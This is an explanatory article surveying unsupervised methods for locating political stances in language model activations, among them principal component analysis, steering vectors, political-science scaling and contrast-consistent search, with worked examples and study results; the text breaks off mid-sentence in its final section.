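# Finding political alignment inside a language model without labelled political data

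## What does it mean to find politics inside a model without labels?

A large language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict how a text continues. The training text includes news, speeches and arguments, so the model has to learn a good deal about politics to predict well. Its answers to political questions also tend to lean one way. Researchers can look for both the knowledge and the lean in the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Most have used labels. They collect texts whose politics they already know, such as tweets by Democrats and Republicans, and fit a classifier that uses the network's internal numbers to tell the two groups apart. Unlabelled, or unsupervised, methods start with the internal numbers alone, or nearly alone, and the researcher then checks whether anything political stands out.

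### Activations and directions

Before a language model can process the sentence "The government should raise taxes on the rich," software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in many of the studies, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Like most language models, it is a transformer. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then reworks each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. Because of the attention steps, the activation at "rich" can reflect the whole sentence.

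Each layer adds its result to the list it received instead of replacing that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers can therefore use what an early layer added, unless a layer in between cancels it.

An activation is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and much of the field works on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a compact version of this linear representation hypothesis: an activation is a fixed background b plus a weighted sum of directions, h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v has length 1 and the directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. To measure how strongly one concept is present, take the projection of the activation onto its direction:

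s = h·v

In a two-dimensional example, if the activation at the end of the tax sentence is h = (2, 1) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) points towards the economic left, the score is s = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The other directions add almost nothing to the score because they are nearly perpendicular to v. But the background b can shift the score, so zero is not necessarily the political centre.

Steering uses the same direction to change the model's behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation:

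h' = h + αv

With α = −3, the activation becomes (0.2, −1.4) and its score drops from 2 to −1. Since v has length 1, the score always moves by exactly α. If the model then continues the tax sentence with reasons to cut taxes, that is evidence that later layers respond to changes along v. The size of the push is a matter of judgement. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) sets it to about a third of the activation's length, so that the push is proportionally equal for every direction tested.

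The hypothesis is weaker than its wide use suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, and evidence for one concept in one model is little evidence for another concept or another model, so researchers need to test each model to see whether it represents politics as a direction.

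### Three things a method might find

Suppose a method finds a direction on which the tax sentence scores 2. The score could reflect what the model has learned about politics. American Democrats favour higher taxes on the rich more often than Republicans do, and a model that has learned this can better predict the next line of a campaign speech. Even a politically neutral model would need to learn this to predict such speeches well.

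The score could also reflect the stance of a persona or author in the text. The sentence may come from a senator's speech, or a user may have asked the model to answer as a socialist. To continue the text well, the model has to keep track of whose voice it is writing in. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the version before post-training turns it into an assistant. The model continued in the conservative think tank's voice, in favour of free enterprise and limited government. When the opening named the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that Tam's scale put on the left, the same model wrote "we" on the ACLU's behalf.

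Political alignment usually means the model's own default stance, the side it favours when nobody has asked it to play a part. One way to test this is to ask the model, with no further instructions, whether the government should raise taxes on the rich. *POW* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that most models come out economically left and fairly liberal by default, and a 2024 analysis put 23 of 24 models left of centre. Tam doubts that such tests measure an orientation, because many of them force the model to agree or disagree, which rules out a balanced answer. Tam instead gave the post-trained Llama 84 open-ended prompts, and it responded to the political ones with neutral surveys of the arguments. Both findings can be right, in which case the default stance depends partly on the form of the question.

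Tam's experiment also shows that projections onto a direction can mislead about the model's default stance even when the direction sorts authors correctly. The direction came from a classifier that separates Republican from Democratic tweets well. On the 84 openings, the post-trained model's scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, but the text it wrote was neutral.

So the score of 2 is ambiguous until someone changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. For example, the same tax sentence could be given to a conservative speaker who quotes it to mock it. If the score stays near 2, the direction probably follows the content of the sentence. If it falls, the direction has more to do with the speaker. Neither result would show how the model answers when a user asks about taxes.

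### What a human supplies

Methods differ in how much information a person supplies beforehand. In a labelled method, the person supplies examples and the political position of each, for instance by marking the tax sentence as left-wing or recording that its author is a Democrat. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, sorted by party. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted models to write as each of 552 American politicians, then fitted probes (simple predictive models) to scores derived from those politicians' votes.

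A word-guided method needs no examples of this kind, only a few words or prompts that name the concept. Kozlowski and colleagues build each axis from ten pairs of opposed words by averaging the differences between the two words' activations. A person chooses the word pairs but doesn't label the tax sentence, whose position on the axis is determined by its activation.

In a fully unlabelled method, a person supplies a model and a body of text that was not selected for its politics. The text might include the tax sentence among a million others about subjects such as football and plumbing. The algorithm returns candidate directions, for instance the ones along which the activations vary most, or the entries of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder has learned. Someone then reads the texts that score high and low on a direction and decides whether it deserves a political name. Barez, Wu and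 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the unlabelled approach back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis to the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word.

A method can use an algorithm that needs no labels and still depend on labelled data. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses principal component analysis, which needs no labels, in one of its methods. But it computes the components from the differences between left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topic. A person had to write or sort those statements first, so the method counts as labelled.

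### Why do without labels?

With labelled data, the researcher knows what the resulting direction is supposed to mean and can count how often it predicts the correct label. A method that doesn't use labels may find nothing political.

A label fixes the axis a probe looks for before anyone has examined the model. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that learned from records of Othello games, in which two players place black and white discs. Linear probes trained to read from its activations whether a disc was black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which might suggest that the network did not represent the board linearly. Probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 percent, because the network represented the discs relative to the player whose turn it was. A better label solved the problem, but somebody had to think of it first.

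The same mistake is easy to make with politics. Hu and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which people commonly describe as far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. A single left-right label hides this difference. They also found that in a Llama model the activations for right-wing statements about markets mixed with those for left-wing statements about civil liberty. They therefore use separate labels for economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions. This helps with those four dimensions but doesn't show whether the model also divides politics along another one.

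The labels are also mostly American. According to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), studies of models' political leanings largely concern the United States. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) shows how much this focus can miss. Lim and Röttger asked four models to write about 60 issues concerning the US and China, in English and in Chinese. On the China-related issues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 produced one-sidedly favourable texts 10.9 percent of the time in English and 30.2 percent in Chinese. For Llama-3.3, an American model, the rate was 7.0 percent in English and 16.7 percent in Chinese. A classifier trained only to separate Democrats from Republicans has no obvious category for a difference over Tibet or Taiwan. A method without labels could in principle find such a difference if the text it uses covers those issues.

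### How political science finds an axis without labels

Political scientists have recovered left-right axes without labels since the 1980s. Their best-known measure, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal's DW-NOMINATE, uses votes in the US Congress and no information about what the bills say. The Voteview website publishes the scores, and its *About the project* page compares the result to a road map, with legislators placed close together if their voting records are similar.

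Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, explain the procedure with a legislature of three. Legislator A votes yea on two bills, B votes yea and then nay, and C votes nay on both. The model gives each legislator an ideal point on a line, and gives each bill two points, one for the outcome if it passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for the nearer outcome, with some room for error. In one dimension, and with the simplest scaling, the probability of a yea is

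P(yea) = Φ(β[exp(−d²ᵧ/2) − exp(−d²ₙ/2)])

where dᵧ and dₙ are the distances from the legislator to the yea and nay outcomes, β sets how consistent voters are, and Φ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Everson and colleagues put the first bill's outcomes at 0.3 (yea) and 0.7 (nay), the second's at −0.3 and −0.1, and set β to 5. If A stands at −1, the formula gives A's two yeas a joint probability of about 60 percent. If A stands at 0.6, it gives 12 percent. So A belongs on the left of the line, and by the same reasoning B lands in the middle and C on the right.

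The real procedure does this for thousands of legislators and roll calls at once. It fixes the legislators' positions while it adjusts the bills, then does the reverse, and repeats, with a further step for the scaling, until it can't make the recorded votes any more probable. It leaves out only roll calls with a minority smaller than 2.5 percent. One dimension accounts for about 83 percent of individual votes across American history, and a second raises this only to 85 percent.

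The calculation doesn't determine which end of the line is liberal. Reversing the line leaves every distance, and therefore every probability, unchanged. People add the words "liberal" and "conservative" after looking at who falls where. Everson and colleagues stress that the dimensions are "purely formal", and scholars still dispute what the scores measure. Some read them as ideology, while others think they partly reflect two parties competing for office. Kim and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE scores as labels for their probes, although the method that produces those scores uses no labels itself.

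Only people who vote on bills have voting records, so *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) estimates political positions from words instead. Its model sorts the vocabulary of a set of texts into topics and gives each author a position x. Each word has a slope η within each topic, and an author's position multiplies the word's expected count in that topic by exp(xη). If η is 0.7, an author at 1 uses the word about twice as often as an author at 0, and an author at −1 about half as often. If η is zero, the author's position doesn't affect the word's expected count. The algorithm takes as input who wrote each text and how often each word occurs, and finds the topics, slopes and positions that fit the counts.

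The model largely separated Democrats from Republicans in the Senate of 2015 to 2017 using only their speeches, without party labels or votes. Its positions correlated at 0.88 with positions estimated from votes. On immigration, the language at one end of the scale included "Dreamers", while the language at the other included "homeland security". Vafa and colleagues called the ends liberal and conservative after seeing how the parties had separated. The axis depends on whose texts the model is given, and it ran from progressive to moderate when they used tweets by the Democratic presidential candidates of 2020.

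The method also doesn't distinguish mentioning a policy from supporting it. It placed Jeff Sessions, whose voting record was conservative, among the moderates, partly because of a speech attacking DACA, a programme that gave work permits to people who had come to the country illegally as children. Liberals mention DACA far more often than conservatives do, and a model that only counts words can't separate criticism from support. "The government should never raise taxes on the rich" has almost the same word counts as the sentence without "never". A language model's activations reflect word order and context, so searching them has an advantage over counting words.

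In another respect, Congress is the easier case, because its votes and speeches are already political and most of them divide along party lines. A language model's activations also encode grammar, topic, tone and knowledge of unrelated subjects such as cooking, so politics may make up only a small share of what they encode.

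## Does a political axis appear where a model varies most?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It needs little computing power, so it is a natural first method. If politics accounts for much of the difference between the texts a researcher feeds to a model, one of the leading directions should be political. Whether politics accounts for that much depends largely on which texts the researcher picks.

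### From activations to components

The researcher runs n texts through the model and saves one activation per text at a chosen layer. Some researchers take the activation at the last token, and others average over all the tokens. The researcher then centres the activations by subtracting their average, μ, from each text's activation h, so that h − μ describes how that text differs from the average.

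The algorithm then searches for the direction v, of length 1, along which these differences spread out most:

variance along v = (1/n) Σ ((hᵢ − μ)·v)²

The sum runs over all n texts. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier components, until no variance remains. A component's share is its variance divided by the total variance. With n texts there are at most n − 1 components, so 30 texts give no more than 29, even in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

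To interpret a component, the researcher sorts the texts by their scores, (h − μ)·v, and reads those at each extreme. If union leaflets collect at one end and editorials against taxes at the other, the component may be political. *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (2019) repeats the common criticism that political scientists' unsupervised scaling methods don't show which policy dimension the scores capture, if any. Depending on the data, researchers have read such scores as a left-right scale or as attitudes to European integration.

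Centring also removes everything the texts have in common, so PCA can only find political leanings that differ between texts. If a model leans equally far left in its answers to a hundred questions, that lean is part of μ, and subtracting μ removes it.

### When topic outweighs party

Suppose a model's activations have just two dimensions, one for topic and one for party, and the researcher has four texts:

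| Text | (topic, party) | After subtracting the topic's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat on taxes | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Republican on taxes | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Democrat on abortion | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Republican on abortion | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

The average of the four points is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. The variance is 9 along topic and 1 along party, so topic accounts for 90 percent of the total and party for 10 percent. The first component points along topic, with tax texts at one end and abortion texts at the other. Party is the second component, which is easy to spot here because there are only two. In a real model, differences in genre, tone, length and dozens of topics could all come before party.

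One remedy is to subtract each topic's mean, which is (3, 0) for the tax texts and (−3, 0) for the abortion texts. Party then accounts for all of the remaining variance, as the last column shows. But the researcher has to know each text's topic, which is itself a label, though not a political one. Unlike PCA, the word-count model of Vafa and colleagues estimates topics and positions together, so it doesn't need topic labels.

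*Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction* (2023) reports a similar effect in real political writing. For an author's writings on a single theme, filtering the context out of each document's numerical representation raised the first component's share of the variance from 22 to 39 percent on average. But a larger share doesn't make a component political. The paper also describes a separate vector trained with ideology labels, and even in that vector the parties separated along the second component.

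Unbalanced texts cause a different problem. If the researcher has only the Republican text on taxes and the Democratic text on abortion, the only component points along (0.95, 0.32) and separates the two parties perfectly. But a new Democratic text on taxes, at (3, −1), scores about 2.5 on it, close to the 3.2 of the Republican tax text and far from the −3.2 of the Democratic abortion text. The component mostly reflects topic, and it looked political only because each party had written about a different subject.

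### Picking a component and deciding which end is left

A researcher who suspects that politics sits in a later component can use labels to find it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for languages. It centres the last-token activations of sentences in two languages, keeps the top 150 components and selects the one on which the languages lie furthest apart relative to their spread. The same procedure would select the party component in the four-text example, but the method would no longer be fully unlabelled. With 150 candidates and few texts, some component is also likely to separate the two groups by chance, so the researcher would need to confirm the choice on new texts.

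People also tend to use labels again to decide which end of a component is which. As with DW-NOMINATE, the calculation doesn't determine this, because the variance formula squares each score, so the software may return v or −v. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) applied PCA to the answers of 184 Swiss parliamentarians to 67 policy questions, and reversed the first component in its charts so that left-wing parties would appear on the left.

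An axis's arbitrary sign is harmless when everyone knows the parties, but it matters when a researcher compares many runs. In *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, Parschan (2026) ran 17 algorithms for placing political texts on a left-right scale, using manifestos, speeches and tweets from Germany and the United States. Several of them don't determine which end of the scale is left. Among the algorithms whose settings otherwise had almost no overall effect on the scores, between 19 and 53 percent of runs came out mirrored. Averaging such runs would cancel out much of a real left-right difference. Parschan corrected this by flipping every run in which a few fixed parties appeared in the wrong order. This takes very little labelling, but it settles only the sign and can't turn a topic component into a political one.

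### Political data and political texts

When every entry in the data is a political opinion, the first component often looks political. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies PCA to policy preferences estimated from a language model's simulations of 38 American politicians and party platforms. The first component accounts for 76.6 percent of the variance, and Democrats and Republicans lie towards opposite ends. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares the ideological positions of language models prompted in different languages. Its first component accounts for 54.7 percent and runs roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounts for 11.3 percent and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order, an axis that American party labels would not have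 revealed.

Both analyses use stated preferences or answers rather than activations. They also exclude most of the other variation inside a model, such as differences in grammar, genre and topic. They are evidence that PCA can recover a political axis once researchers have removed nearly all other variation.

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, come closer to a test on activations. They used statements that a language model wrote from particular points of view, four of them political: conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ rights. For each view, there were 300 statements that a person holding it would make and 300 that such a person would not. They ran these through three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then applied PCA to the last-token activations from both kinds of statement together. In Llama 3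 8B, the two kinds of anti-immigration statement overlapped heavily along the leading components in the first layer but separated in later layers. The other views and models showed similar trends.

The researchers used labels to choose the texts so that the two halves of each set differed politically, which made politics a large source of variation by design. The algorithm did not receive the labels, but the researchers used them again to measure how well it separated the halves. The resulting axis also need not run from left to right. The liberal set includes "Women should be subservient to men" as a statement a liberal would reject, and the conservative set contains no such sentence. A component that separates the two halves of the liberal set may therefore run from liberal statements to statements that hardly anyone would endorse.

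The result supports only the claim that, if a researcher already has a balanced set of statements for and against a political view, the difference between the two sides is large enough to show up in the leading components. We can't infer from it whether the same would happen with a million ordinary web pages.

### What varies most between characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used material with no political purpose to study how the characters a model can play differ from one another inside the model, and where its default character, the helpful assistant, sits among them. They drew up 275 roles with the help of another language model, including editor, jester, ghost and leviathan. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined each with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had played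 the role fully, partly or not at all.

The researchers then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the answer tokens to get a vector for each role. They averaged full and partial performances separately, so one role could give two vectors. After filtering out roles with too few usable answers, they had 377 vectors for Llama 3.3 70B, 448 for Gemma 2 27B and 463 for Qwen 3 32B. For each model, they subtracted the mean and ran PCA.

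It took 4 components to capture 70 percent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component had bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The order of roles along this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Lu and colleagues then projected the default assistant onto the components. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of the other nine they checked. They concluded that the first component roughly measures how close a character is to the default assistant.

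The leading components seem to predate the model's training as an assistant. The researchers gave the base version of Gemma the answers that the post-trained version had written, and repeated the analysis. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is good evidence that the base model already distinguishes characters in much the same way when it reads their answers. The comparison can't show that the base model would play the characters in the same way, because the post-trained version wrote all the answers.

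None of the components that Lu and colleagues interpret is political. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers and procrastinators, while in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic. The third component differs between models, and its labels have question marks. Lu and colleagues also repeated the study with 240 character traits instead of roles, and found axes such as calm to impulsive, analytical to intuitive and accessible to erudite.

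This is weak evidence against a political component. Lu and colleagues interpreted only the first three components, and it takes another 16 to reach 70 percent of the variance in Llama, so one of those could be political. The questions were also unlikely to bring out political differences. One asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work, and a socialist and a libertarian might well give the same answer. A political version of the study would need roles that differ in their politics and questions on which they disagree. Researchers could then place the default assistant on any political component, as Lu and colleagues did for the first component. In Tam's result with Llama 3.1 8B, the scores leaned Republican while the text was neutral, which is a reason to check such a placement against what the model writes.

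For most of their experiments, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors, rather than as the first component from PCA. At the middle layer, this difference had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. They recommend it over PCA for work on other models, because another model's first component may not match this axis. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt other identities, so the direction affects behaviour. The researchers used PCA to find a candidate direction and a comparison between known groups to measure it. The same approach could work for politics, but someone would have to decide which texts or roles belong on each side.

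### What varies between a model's own answers

The variation can also come from sampling a model repeatedly on the same prompt. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) sampled 30 answers to a single prompt at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. They averaged the activations over each answer at the second-to-last layer, ran PCA on the 30 averages and kept the top two components. To name a component, they steered the model along it in both directions and gave the two resulting texts to a judge model. The judge gave a one-word label, such as "formality" or "sarcasm", and decided which direction had more of that quality.

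They repeated this for 20 prompts, which produced 40 labelled components. Separately, eight people wrote down the stylistic controls they wanted for each prompt. A label counted as a match if it was close enough in meaning to one of these requests, according to a standard similarity measure. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 percent of the labels matched. The eight people also rated the labels against the steered texts, and in 75.6 percent of the ratings they judged the label mostly or highly accurate.

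PCA matched more labels when applied to the activations than to the text alone, but this advantage depended on the model. When Mallavarapu and Gu applied PCA to embeddings of the finished answers, which a separate encoder had computed from the text, only 38.4 percent of labels matched, and the components mostly followed length and shared vocabulary. The activations of DeepSeek-7B-Chat did no better, at 35.3 percent, because formatting and structure dominated the top two components. Stylistic differences may have appeared in lower components, which Mallavarapu and Gu did not examine. If so, format played the same role here as topic did in the four-text example.

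The study tested style, rhetoric and emotional tone. It was very unlikely to report a political axis, because the judge had to use a single word for style and could not name the subject matter. If one component had separated answers in favour of a tax from answers against it, the judge might have called the difference "assertiveness".

A political test would start with a contested question, such as whether the government should raise taxes on the rich, and would let the judge describe a difference in position. People who don't know the scores would rate the stance of each answer. The researchers would have to hold length and formatting constant, which Mallavarapu and Gu did not do, and compare the result with embeddings of the text. They would also need to test whether the axis found with the tax question sorts answers about abortion or immigration, since it might capture only opinions on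 taxes.

Even a careful version could miss a politically slanted model. If all 30 answers support the tax, centring removes the shared stance, and the components describe whatever else differs between the answers. If all 30 are neutral surveys of the arguments, like those Tam got from the post-trained Llama, the answers don't differ in stance either. PCA would not show which model leans, so someone would have to read the answers to find out.

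### Searching for the largest effect

PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that most affect the model's later computation. Another unlabelled method searches for large effects directly. Mallavarapu and Gu describe it as closely related to their own method, except that it has to train something for each behaviour it finds.

In its simplest form, the search learns a steering vector θ. The researcher adds θ to the activations at an early layer and measures how far the activations z at a later layer move from their usual values. An optimiser adjusts θ to make that movement as large as possible while keeping the length of θ fixed at R:

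maximise Σ ‖z(θ) − z(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

The sum runs over the tokens of one or more prompts. To get a variety of vectors, the researcher can require each new one to be perpendicular to those already found. If the vector length R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. At lengths in between, some of the learned vectors change the model's behaviour in a coherent way. Random vectors of the same length usually change only the wording.

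In an experiment with 32 such vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, most only changed the wording of the usual answer. One made the model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When a user asked how to tame a cat, the model advised feeding it raw fish, as a player would in the game. Another vector had a similar effect for Dungeons & Dragons. In a smaller Qwen model, 7 of 32 vectors made the model work through an arithmetic problem in steps instead of guessing, and one of them raised accuracy on similar problems from 11 to 63 percent.

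A variant trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, instead of a single vector. In one experiment on Qwen1.5-14B, the training rewarded an adapter for moving the model's word predictions away from their usual values and for keeping them confident, since otherwise the model produced nonsense. Each adapter's vector was the average difference between the model's activations with and without the adapter. Of 20 trained adapters, 5 gave vectors that a person could interpret and that reproduced the adapter's effect. Three were clear: one made the model ask follow-up questions, one made it preachier and one made it more empathetic. The fourth seemed to add a third character to the conversation, but reversing the vector produced alliterative, poetic text. The fifth made the model mention more often that it was an AI. Another adapter made the model rude almost everywhere,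 but its vector couldn't reproduce the rudeness, so a search for single directions would have missed that behaviour.

Neither search found a political vector. This is unsurprising because the prompts weren't chosen to bring out political disagreement, and prompts about taxes or immigration might still reveal one. But it may be hard to find. The vector search did well at recovering conspicuous behaviours that the researcher had trained into a small model, such as announcing a love of cheese in response to certain sums. It failed to recover a subtler one, in which the model swapped addition for multiplication within otherwise normal working. A political lean is often subtle in a similar way, since it may change which arguments come first or how much space each side gets while the answer stays on topic.

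If such a search found a vector that makes a model argue for lower taxes, this would show that the model can make that argument, which a simple instruction would also show. It would not show that the model's default answers depend on that direction, because the search may push activations to values they never reach in ordinary use. A fairer first test would be to train a mild political slant into a model, run the search without using any information about the slant, and count how often one of the vectors strengthens or reverses the slant on questions not used in the search.

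## Can consistency between opposite answers reveal a political stance?

Principal components and searches for large effects make no assumption about what a stance is. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), another unlabelled method, relies on the consistency of beliefs. Someone who thinks the state should raise taxes on the rich accepts the answer "yes" when asked whether it should, and rejects "no". CCS therefore looks for a direction on which the two answers to the same question get opposite scores. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS for factual questions, to find out whether a model's activations contain the right answer even when its output is wrong.

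### How the method works

The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair by writing it out once with each answer, such as "The state should raise taxes on the rich: yes" and "The state should raise taxes on the rich: no". The researcher then runs both texts through the model and saves the last-token activations, h⁺ for "yes" and h⁻ for "no".

The most obvious difference between the two is the final word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" activation, and does the same on the "no" side:

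h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, p = σ(θ·h̃ + b), where θ is the direction, b is a constant and σ is an S-shaped curve. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two outputs sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the second term, confidence, gets smaller as one of the two outputs approaches zero. If the tax pair gets p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and two outputs of 0.9 give 1.45.

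The probe's output is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85. An average above 0.5 counts as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other, but the loss doesn't determine which answer goes with which side. Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy.

They tested the method on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, against 67.2 percent for the models' direct answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by starting prompts with wrongly answered questions. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This result makes CCS attractive for politics, because a model that gives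 neutral answers, as the post-trained Llama did for Tam, might still favour one side internally. But most of the other models were not misled, so they provided little test of whether the probe stays accurate when direct answers get worse.

### What a political probe could be following

Unlike a factual question, the tax question has no correct answer to check the probe against. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a few hundred policy questions. The table shows what the probe would output for three of them, depending on what it tracks, if the model leans left on all three and the prompt names a conservative speaker.

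| What the probe follows | Raise taxes on the rich? | Ban abortion? | Ban handguns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own agreement | yes | no | yes |
| Which answer is typical of the left | yes | no | yes |
| The speaker's view | no | yes | no |
| Whether the question mentions guns | no | no | yes |

The top two rows are identical, so if the model favours the left-wing answers, these questions can't separate that preference from knowledge of what the left thinks. The speaker's row is the reverse of the top two, but the loss can't distinguish it from them because it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "yes". To tell the three apart, the researcher would need questions on which the model disagrees with the left, and speakers who agree with the model on some issues and disagree on others.

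### Why any property of the questions will do

The last row may look like something the loss would rule out, since a question about guns is about guns whichever answer follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that it doesn't. Take any yes/no property of the questions, and let h = 1 for questions that have it and h = 0 for the rest. Here h = 1 if the question mentions guns. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its two loss terms are

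consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero

The loss can't go below zero, so no probe does better. The verdict is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, which means "yes" to every question about guns and "no" to every other question, whatever the model's politics. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes: for any probe, there is another with the same loss that sorts the questions in any way one likes. (It uses a slightly corrected confidence term that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike.)

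These results show what the loss permits, but not that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it. For the gun probe to be linear, the model must have a direction whose score depends on the combination of topic and answer, say +1 for "guns, yes" and "other topic, no", and −1 for the other two combinations. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models do represent such combinations. If half the questions mention guns, the average score on this direction is zero for both "yes" and "no" answers, so normalisation doesn't change it.

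### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then checked what training finds in practice, using Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and an instruction-tuned version of T5. They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points in each setting. They also ran PCA and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the same contrast pairs.

In one experiment, the pairs were about whether a film review was positive or negative, and the researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, none of the three methods judged the reviews better than chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100 percent accuracy. The instruction-tuned T5 was less affected, although some of its CCS probes also sorted the prompts by the added word.

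Another version added a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, a fictional expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. In Chinchilla and T5-11B, stating her opinion once led the methods to predict it instead of the review's sentiment. In the instruction-tuned model, this took several emphatic repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only detect whether the final word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one in the sentence about Alice, rather than represent her opinion.

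The experiment closest to politics only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options, and in the prompt's worked examples Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave wrong answers to avoid the word "company". On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give. These probes were mostly right on other texts, so they had not simply failed at the task. PCA and k-means mostly chose the correct topic on both kinds of text, as did the probes for the instruction-tuned T5.

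Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this with Mistral-7B. None of their probes tracked Alice's view, although the model's direct answers followed it, and the accuracy of those answers on company texts fell from 96 to 39 percent. The researchers suspect that the smaller model represents her view less distinctly. The effect may therefore be limited to some models, but both results are a problem for anyone studying politics. A probe on Chinchilla could detect a character's stance that a researcher would take for the model's, while a character's politics could change Mistral's answers without the probes detecting it.

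Leaving characters out of the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rest of the wording still affects accuracy. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge whether claims were true. CCS probes were right 66 percent of the time with a plain prompt, 73 percent with added instructions to be literal and careful, and 76 percent when the prompt presented these as instructions to a Professor Smith. A probe trained on labelled data scored 81 percent with all three prompts.

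Burns hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that a researcher could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model probably also tracks what different political groups believe, and each group consistently accepts a claim and rejects its opposite. With factual questions, a researcher can at least discard features that give many wrong answers. Policy questions have no answer key, and a socialist's and a libertarian's answers to them can be equally consistent.

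### The consistency term does little of the work

To use PCA, the researcher subtracts h̃⁻ from h̃⁺ for each pair and takes the first principal component of the differences, with no consistency requirement. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that this was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS in the original experiments. In their own experiments, the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

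The algebra explains much of this. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two normalised activations along some direction. Their averages are zero, so the variance of the difference is

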